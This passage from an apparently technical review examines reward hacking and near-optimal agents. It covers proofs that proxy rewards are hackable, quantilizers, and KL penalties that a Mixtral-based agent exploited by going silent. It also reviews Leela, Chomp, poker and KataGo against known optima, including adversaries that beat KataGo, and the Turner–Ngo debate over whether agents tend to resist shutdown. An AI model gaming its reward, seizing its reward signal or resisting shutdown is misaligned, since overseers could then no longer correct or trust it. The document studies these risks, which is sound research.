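Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards it only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows a deterministic policy, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the intended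 reward.

Randomisation removes this safety. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, gets 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner (own calculation).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, either they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. So any useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the intended reward is hackable.

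The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow for the whole run. If a pair is unhackable and neither function is constant across policies, the two functions share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixing these in different proportions gives any value in between. So for any other policy, there is a mixture with the same value under the proxy and a mixture with the same value under the intended reward. If these two mixtures differ, the policy is better than a mixture halfway between them under one function and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If they are the same for every policy, the two functions rank all policies alike. A separate argument extends the result to stationary policies.

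Finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic stationary policies of a finite MDP, are an exception. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and doesn't value them all equally. The second function turns some strict preferences into ties, or some ties into strict preferences. An example at the fork is a proxy that gives both room A and "off" a reward of 0.85.

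*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts, but the policies' counts must also not all lie on a straight line. For example, if there are only two policies and one is better under the intended reward, a proxy reward can only rank them the same way, reverse the ranking or value both equally.

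Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, which are the ones a good learning algorithm should find. For any ε above zero, it holds on the set of all ε-optimal stochastic policies. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose one action with at least some fixed probability below 1.

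The proxy that gives "off" the same reward as room A shows why. One agent always switches off, and another enters A 99 per cent of the time and B otherwise. Both are within 0.05 of the proxy's optimum. The first agent scores higher on the proxy, 7.65 to 7.60, but the second scores higher on the intended reward, 7.60 to 7.20. The same reversal occurs for a smaller ε if the second agent enters B less often (own calculations). Two exactly optimal policies can't produce such a reversal, because the proxy gives them the same value.

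Hackability need not be serious, because a reversal of any size makes a pair hackable. If the proxy and the intended reward differ by at most η everywhere, the reasoning behind the first bound shows that a policy with a higher proxy value can be worse under the intended reward by at most 2η/(1 − γ) (own calculation). Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest that later work could count only reversals above some threshold. A proxy close enough to the intended reward everywhere would pass such a test, even if it is hackable under the current definition.

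The definition also treats the two reward functions symmetrically. Skalse and colleagues point out that complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high intended reward is mostly harmless, because training is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by chance. They stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking, but they still recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment.

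### Stopping short on purpose

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A larger ε is not enough, because it only allows more policies. Suppose again that the proxy gives room C a reward of 1, so that C has a proxy value of 9. A 1.35-optimal agent may enter room A, but it may still enter C. A satisficing agent that chooses with equal probability among all options with a proxy value above 7 enters C a third of the time (own calculations).

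Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead limits optimisation by sampling from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and samples only from the top share q of the distribution, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions within that share. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it chooses the highest-ranked action that people ever take.

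Suppose people at the fork enter room A 60 per cent of the time, switch the agent off 30 per cent of the time, enter B 9.9 per cent of the time and enter C 0.1 per cent of the time. The proxy overrates C as before. The table gives the average loss in intended value (own calculations):

| q | Probability of entering room C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.68 |
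| 0.001 | 100% | 6.75 |

Moderate optimisation does better here than both imitation and full optimisation. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 avoids most of people's ordinary mistakes, and it rarely enters C because people rarely enter it.

A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this limit as 10 times for sampling from the top 10 per cent and 100 times for sampling from the top 1 per cent. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost.

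Unlike a bound on ε, a quantilizer protects against harms that the proxy ignores, such as the delivery robot breaking the vase, but only if those harms are rare in the base distribution. If people break the vase one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may break it as often as one time in ten.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. If it samples from the top half at each of 20 steps, a particular series of actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution (own calculation). Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over plans. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

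*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the best strategy depends on how the proxy can be wrong. It treats the difference between the intended and the proxy reward as a hidden reward, and assumes that the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden reward can never be positive, a quantilizer's intended reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q, and no strategy offers a better guarantee. If hidden gains can be unlimited but losses can't, either pure imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both can be unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything, because the average hidden loss of people's actions may look acceptable only thanks to rare actions with huge hidden benefits, which a quantilizer might leave out.

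Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. Agents that fully optimised the proxies exploited them every time. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three tasks, but only the strictest one, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The tested quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated those in the theorem.

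### Closeness to a prediction of a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation by penalising the model for departing from a base policy. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide the model's probability of each action by the base policy's probability of the same action, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the actions the model takes. The divergence is in units called nats.

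Always doing something that the base policy does with probability p therefore adds ln(1/p) nats to the KL divergence. That is 2.3 nats if p is one in ten and 10 nats if p is about one in 22,000. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules it out. Even with a trustworthy base policy, however, a KL limit may not be safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that problems similar to those they found for unrestricted optimisation persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

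Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further weakness. In a language model, the base policy is a learned prediction of what people would do, rather than a trusted person's policy. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and the prediction gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The prediction is very good, since the person's policy diverges from it by only 0.005 nats. But an agent that follows the prediction exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person's policy, because the agent takes the action 0.5 per cent of the time and the person never does (own calculation, based on their proof).

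An agent can make much more use of this in a novel situation. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that weights hypotheses about human behaviour by the length of their programs, as AIXI does with environments. If a hypothesis has predicted people well so far, adding a few lines of code to it produces a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that nearly maximise the agent's reward. Because the event has never happened, no data can distinguish the two.

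The second hypothesis therefore keeps a share of the predictor's weight that depends only on how much code it adds. If it adds 20 bits, its weight is at least about a millionth of the first one's. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the second hypothesis forever for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that achieves nearly the maximum reward with a penalty limited in this way, even if the people being imitated would never behave like that.

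More training data hardly helps. As simple events occur in the data, they stop being unprecedented, so the simplest unprecedented event left takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This is dangerous if, as the argument assumes, nearly maximal proxy reward is itself a bad outcome, for example because the agent can obtain it only by taking control of its reward signal. Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures differences in probability rather than ratios, would be worse. Under that limit, the agent is more likely than the base policy to take an action only if the action is exactly optimal for the proxy, even if the base policy is the trusted person's own.

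Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original model playing the student. The agent's reward was an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

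With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated the silence as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, silence was the natural continuation and used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the prediction but diverged from real people by more than 10 nats.

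Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model above the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of pairs and above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent. Longer conversations with the same total budget gave the agent fewer nats per token, but silence did not become less frequent.

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit the fact that a predictor doesn't rule out simple behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas their theorem concerns policies that are simple because a short program can search for high reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal predictor, and the results come from only three training runs for each budget, excluding a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

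As a remedy, they propose a more pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The theory can guarantee with high probability that the true description of the trusted person is among those hypotheses. If it is, the base policy never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so an agent within 10 nats of the base policy is also within 10 nats of the person.

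When the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. This probability tends to zero over time. Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because it is an open question how to approximate such a base policy with a feasible amount of computation.

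## How trained agents compare with known optima

Every bound so far depends on how far an agent is from the optimum. For most trained agents, nobody knows this distance, because measuring it requires the optimal value, and designers usually train an agent because they can't compute that value. In a few games and simulated tasks, researchers have computed the optimum or a limit on the agent's distance from it.

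### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but tables of perfect play cover endgames with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, Leela learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

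The test covered about 20.7 million positions, which are all the distinct positions with three or four pieces in nine types of endgame, except those where every move leads to the same result. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Winning slowly doesn't count as a mistake. Haque and colleagues tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each with and without a search of 400 simulated continuations per move (totals and percentages are own calculations):

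| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network with search made about one mistake per 29,000 positions. It made none in positions with three pieces, and more than half of its mistakes came in endgames where each side has a king and a pawn.

In the endgame of queen against rook, Haque and colleagues found that search corrected all of the network's mistakes when checkmate was close, so the remaining ones were in positions where it was many moves away. Without search, the network erred more often at distances from checkmate that few positions share. It erred in about 2 per cent of drawn positions, which are rare in this endgame, but in only 0.15 per cent of won ones. Rare positions may be harder because the network saw fewer of them in training, but Haque and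 colleagues had not yet counted how often such positions appeared in the training data.

A short search can also make the choice of move worse. In one pawn endgame, the network alone ranked the winning move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move because the network slightly overrated the position it led to. The search settled on the winning move after 2,700 simulations.

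Longer searches don't always correct a network's errors. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5 per cent followed a single capture, partly because Leela's network had rated that move as promising.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can identify the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left corner loses.

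They also trained agents with an extra signal that rewarded the network for agreeing with the solver. Each kind of agent played 60 games against itself, and Kong and colleagues then tested it on positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in these games | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
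| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

The standard agent's first move was a mistake in every game on both rectangular Chomp boards. It played every winning position correctly in the sample games on the square 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. Square boards have a simple winning rule, which is to take the square diagonally next to the losing corner and then copy the opponent's moves on the other arm of the remaining L. Nobody knows such a simple rule for rectangular boards in general.

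The solver-trained agent for the 10 × 11 board shows the difference between playing optimally from the start state and playing optimally from every state. It made no mistakes in 60 complete games but chose wrongly in six of 35 random positions. On the 9 × 10 board, the solver-trained agent chose correctly in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of its 60 games. A test of 34 positions can easily miss errors this rare, since an agent that errs in 5 per cent of positions has about a one in six chance of passing (own calculation).

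The Connect Four figures are based on a stricter standard than the chess study's. The solver counts only the fastest win or the slowest loss as correct, so some of the "mistakes" don't change the result. But in the sample games, the standard agent repeatedly moved between winning, drawn and losing positions. The results also come from one group's own training runs, and they don't show how a program with as much training as Leela would perform.

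### Poker and a lifetime of play

In poker, players hide their cards and an optimal strategy has to randomise, so nobody can judge a single move as right or wrong. Bowling, Burch and colleagues instead measured a strategy's exploitability in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). Exploitability is how far the strategy's average winnings fall below the value of the game when it plays the opponent that does best against it. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

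Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 14 trillion distinct decision points even when equivalent hands are counted as one. Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for it with CFR+, an algorithm that plays against itself repeatedly. For each action at each decision point, CFR+ keeps a running total of how much more it would have won by taking that action. It chooses actions in proportion to these totals. It also resets negative totals to zero, so an action that has done badly can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

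To choose ε, Bowling and colleagues asked when a person could tell the strategy from an exact solution. They imagined someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the most damaging reply. This comes to about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the unit of stakes), so the standard deviation of the average over a lifetime is

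5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds per game

The player's average has a one in 20 chance of falling at least 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.00105, below its expected value. If the strategy's exploitability is less than 0.00105, even a perfect opponent has at least a one in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.001. Their strategy reached an exploitability of 0.000986, and they called the game "essentially weakly solved".

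This ε is small compared with the effect of luck over a human lifetime of play. Over a billion games, the perfect opponent's expected lead would be more than six standard deviations, so a computer could detect the difference (own calculation).

The bound holds against every possible opponent, but only from the start of the game. In a situation that arises once in 10,000 games even when the opponent steers towards it, the strategy may lose almost 10 big blinds on average (own calculation). It may also play badly after an action that it never takes.

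This approximate equilibrium does support some conclusions about exact ones. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has an advantage under perfect play, worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game. Their strategy opens by merely matching the opponent's bet only 0.06 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence about perfect play, because an exact equilibrium might include that opening more often if it would lose little. Bowling and colleagues also note that different equilibria may involve different play.

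The solution is a table with an entry for every decision point, so it doesn't show that a neural network would come as close to optimal. Checking the bound also took a large computation, because it requires finding the strategy that does best against the solution over the whole game.

### Adversaries in Go

Go is too large for anyone to compute perfect play or a program's exact exploitability, but researchers can train an opponent to find a program's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

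The adversary lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the group. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. But human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

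These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a better adversary might beat it more often. A perfect player scores at least 50 per cent against anyone when each side plays each colour equally often. KataGo scored 2.7 per cent against this adversary, so it fell short by at least 47 percentage points if the colours were evenly split (own calculation).

KataGo can be this exploitable and still beat every ordinary opponent because ordinary games rarely contain the positions it misjudges. Suppose ring-shaped groups decide one ordinary game in 10,000. Misjudging all of them would lower a program's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points (own calculation), and only one self-play game in 10,000 would depend on them. The copies it plays against in training also make the same error and don't exploit it. An adversary that plays for these positions reaches them in almost every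 game.

Search gives limited help because it evaluates positions with the same network. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against a new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

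Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks with this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

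| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

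The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But it didn't generalise to small variations of the attack that human players find no harder to handle. Another adversary used a completely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move.

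Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause than the type of network. They suggest that training against enough different attacks could still work as a defence, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as defending against them.

### Which tasks agents learn to solve exactly

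Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked what makes a task easy or hard to solve exactly. They collected 155 deterministic tasks from shortened Atari games, levels of other video games and small grid worlds. They computed the optimal return for each task by listing every state, in some cases tens of millions.

Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, were trained for five million steps on each task. PPO found an exactly optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. In 36 tasks, neither algorithm found one (own calculation).

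The best predictor of PPO's success in a task was whether it is optimal to always take the action that would give the highest average return if all later actions were random. This is true in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO succeeded in 80 of these (77 per cent) but in only 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent).

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called the effective horizon. (It is unrelated to Kim and Lee's measure of the same name, which concerns discounting.) The definition uses a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and T steps per attempt, this takes

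T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^H steps, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value achievable by choosing k and m so that the chance of finding an optimal policy is at least 50%.

In a task with two actions and ten steps, suppose one action is right at each step. If the only reward is for getting all ten right, random runs almost never earn it, and the algorithm needs about 240 runs per action. If each right action earns a separate reward, about six runs per action are enough. With k = 1, H is about 8.9 in the first case and 3.6 in the second (own calculations, partly with a normal approximation). H stays the same if the agent receives the second set of rewards as one sum at the end, because the random runs also continue to the end. The number of runs depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions, as with the two slot machines earlier, but here the gap is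 calculated as if all later actions were random.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this measure with theoretical limits on how many steps learning takes. The next table covers the tasks PPO solved. The first column gives the rank correlation between each limit and the number of steps PPO needed, and the second gives the typical factor by which the two differed.

| Limit based on | Correlation | Typical factor |
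|---|---|---|
| Worst case for any task of that length | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

Limits based on the number of states are about the right size but hardly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. They suit algorithms that explore systematically, whereas PPO and DQN explore largely at random. The effective horizon also predicted with 86 per cent accuracy whether PPO would find the optimum. But calculating it requires a complete description of the task, and it doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones.

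In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to tasks with randomness. They gave each step in the same tasks a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, always choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random still achieved at least 95 per cent of the optimal return. They also designed an algorithm that explores only at random and looks a few steps ahead. It succeeded in 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed.

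*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests that deep reinforcement learning approximates a naive kind of planning, in which a model of past behaviour predicts which actions lead to success. In 140 small random MDPs, the flaw the paper studies in such policies, incoherence, was greater when the effective horizon was longer.

Standard algorithms can fail to find or keep a good policy even on a simple task with a known optimum. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents adjusted the settings of a search program that looks for a string of ones. With the original reward function and strings of length 100, a variant of DQN found effective policies but lost them as training continued. PPO improved for 40,000 steps and then stagnated without finding a good policy.

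### The standards these agents meet

The results can be sorted by the definitions of near-optimality at the beginning of the report:

| Agent | Standard it meets | Standard it fails, or for which there is no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Leela with search, small endgames | Nearly optimal on average over all positions | Fails from every state: each of its 714 mistakes gives away a win or a draw |
| Solver-trained Chomp agent, 10 × 11 | Optimal from the start in all 60 test games | Fails from every state |
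| Poker strategy | Within 0.001 big blinds of the game's value against any opponent, from the start | No guarantee in situations that rarely arise |
| KataGo | Superhuman against ordinary opponents, at an unknown distance from the optimum | Fails against the worst opponent |
| PPO and DQN, tasks they solved | Exactly optimal from the start | No guarantee in states off the optimal path |

None of these agents is known to be nearly optimal from every state, a property that would have protected the self-modifying agents discussed earlier. The poker strategy comes closest to a worst-case guarantee, and proving this required a calculation over the entire game.

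KataGo's losses also show that a policy with a small ε in one environment may have a large ε in another. Against a fixed opponent, Go is an MDP in which the opponent's replies are part of the environment. A new opponent creates a different MDP, in which different states matter. KataGo might therefore be nearly optimal against every opponent it faced in training and still lose almost every game to one it had never faced.

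## The dispute over optimal policies as a model of trained agents

The Go program KataGo beats the best human players and still loses to a trick that amateurs can learn, so a highly capable agent can be far from optimal. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, disagreed about whether we can learn anything about such agents by studying optimal policies. In an online discussion of the first of those theorems, Turner defended optimal policies as a model, but he later decided that Ngo had been right.

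Ngo began with how an agent comes to have goals. He accepted that a highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably learn to seek power if trained on a random reward function. But a neural network starts with random parameters, and he expected it to get stuck long before it had anything like a goal. Developers also choose the rewards during training, so they might produce agents that are intelligent but lack the traits needed for large-scale ambition.

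Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo replied that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. For example, a human who was optimal for reproductive fitness would probably be born with vast knowledge, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do.

### Convergence proofs and neural networks

Turner's first defence was that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He added in a footnote that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for serious problems.

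A tabular algorithm stores a separate number for every action in every state. Q-learning, the best-known example, converges to the optimal values in a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. At the fork, it stores only four numbers. But an environment described by 300 yes-or-no features can have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (own calculation) and far too many to store in a table. A neural network avoids this problem by using the same parameters for all states. An update that improves its estimate for one state therefore changes its estimates for others, and the proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

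Ngo concluded that almost no interesting agent provably converges to the optimum. He added that everyone would choose an algorithm that works without a proof over one that has a proof but doesn't work.

He was right about the proofs, but an agent can reach an optimum without a proof that it will. PPO did so in 95 of the 155 tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, though those tasks were small. KataGo's losses show that a trained agent can fall short of an optimum on a larger problem. Turner's premise therefore holds for some small tasks but not in general.

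Turner also made an argument that doesn't depend on convergence. He said that if a training method would produce a dangerous agent at the optimum, anyone who expects it to produce a safe one in practice should have a strong explanation. For example, an agent trained on the proxy that overrates room C may behave well only until it discovers the room. This argument is a good reason to examine the optimum of any proposed reward function, but not a basis for predicting what a particular trained agent will do.

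### Whether near-optimality is a better assumption

Turner's second defence was that exactly optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than ε-optimal behaviour, and that anyone who doesn't understand the first has little hope of understanding the second. Turner was right that exactly optimal behaviour is easier to analyse, since one can check exact optimality one state at a time.

Ngo joked in reply that a theory of ε-optimal behaviour would be more useful than a theory of optimal behaviour "by roughly ε". His point was that if optimal policies are nothing like trained agents, policies with nearly the same value probably aren't either.

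This is a fair criticism of theorems that need a small ε, because nobody knows how large ε is for most trained agents. But some later theorems don't need a small ε. The result of Richens and colleagues on world models applies even to agents that achieve their goals at a tenth of the best possible rate, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorems on retargetable procedures don't involve the optimum.

Their proof also supports Turner's claim that optimal policies were a sensible first step, because it reuses the pairing argument from the earlier theorem. Turner began to move beyond optimal policies during the exchange, when he proposed averaging the returns of the policies that an algorithm actually produces.

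### Spherical cows and lookup tables

Turner compared his approach to the physicist's joke about modelling a cow as a sphere. He thought that someone who starts with a sphere and then accounts for the important ways real cows differ from it will do better than someone who refuses to use the model.

Ngo replied that a model isn't useful just because it is simple. He gave behaviourism as an example of an abstraction that made people understand its subject less well. In his version of the spherical cow joke, Turner could only make the cow spherical by giving it infinite weight. The model then actually predicted that the cow would collapse space around it, although it seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill.

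The infinite weight represents computation. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require an infinite amount of it. He described AIXI as brute-force search, which differs from intelligence and looks the same only in the limit. Similarly, he described an optimal tabular policy as a cheat sheet that looks like skill only in very simple cases. He compared such models to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything a person might say.

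The force of Ngo's objection depends on what the theorems are used to show. The poker strategy of Bowling and colleagues is a table, and this doesn't weaken its guarantee. But a trained network, unlike a table, constantly has to generalize from one situation to another, and what it does in a new situation depends on its internal workings. A definition of optimality leaves these out, because an optimal policy is correct everywhere by assumption. The objection is therefore strong against using the theorems to predict how trained agents will behave in unfamiliar situations, and fears about power-seeking mostly concern such situations.

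Ngo also argued that one can understand an agent without knowing the optimal policy. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, would not take over the world.

AlphaStar is an easy example because we know it is harmless: it can only make moves in a game, and the same would be true of a program that played perfectly. Other claims about an agent require knowing the optimal policy. Haque and colleagues could count Leela's mistakes only because tables of perfect play exist for small endgames. Finding a weakness in an agent is easier than measuring how far it falls short of perfect play overall, and the researchers who beat KataGo did so without knowing how to play Go perfectly.

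### Improvements that people can see

Turner accepted that a real agent won't do everything an optimal one would. He imagined laws of physics that would grant unlimited power to any agent that performed a certain convoluted series of actions. Almost every optimal agent would perform those actions at once, but a real agent might never discover them.

Turner therefore proposed using the theory to rule actions out. He didn't know how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate him in two moves. In the same way, people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent isn't shut down. A superintelligent agent should see this too, so Turner predicted that such agents will tend to resist shutdown.

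This argument is much better than one that assumes optimality, because it requires only that the agent avoid losses large enough for people to notice. But agents do not always avoid even these losses. KataGo often failed to detect the danger to its ring of stones until it was too late, and DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, although a human player can see a way out. An agent's abilities may be uneven, so the argument works only where the agent detects such losses at least as well as people do.

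The argument also assumes that we know what the agent is trying to achieve. The prediction about Kasparov is reliable because we know he wants to win. Ngo pointed out that instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training, when it pursues whatever goals it has learned. Those goals may be very different from a random sample of reward functions. For example, neural networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for outcomes. An agent that follows rules could earn a high reward without seeking power.

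Turner called this an important part of the story. He limited his claim to what a superintelligent agent *won't* do if its goal matches the reward, but he still strongly doubted that studying the idealised theory made people worse at reasoning about real agents. Ngo ended the discussion, saying he would rather develop his own arguments than criticise one framework.

### Turner's retraction

By 2021, Turner's view had moved closer to Ngo's. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he called optimal policies unrealistic and said that his paper should not, by itself, significantly change people's views about the risks of real AI. He now thought that the tendency to seek power came from choosing actions for their outcomes and did not require optimality.

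He supported this with a result about agents whose utility depends on their entire history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, these agents have no tendency to avoid shutdown, even if they are exactly optimal. Suppose that pressing "left" switches an agent off permanently, pressing "right" keeps it on, and three more choices between the two buttons follow. Once the agent is off, the buttons do nothing. Eight histories begin with "left" and eight with "right", so if each has a random utility, the best one begins with "left" half the time. But if utility depends only on what the agent observes, and being off always looks the same, "left" leads to one possible outcome and "right" to up to eight. If there are eight, the best outcome follows "left" one time in nine (own calculations).

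Filan also asked in the interview what the theorem's far-sighted agents, which maximise average reward, would do if Pac-Man always ended with the same "game over" screen, however well the player had done. Turner answered that they would not necessarily prefer to stay alive. Filan suggested that this made them a bad model of smart agents, and Turner agreed. He thought one would have to study agents that discount the future slightly instead.

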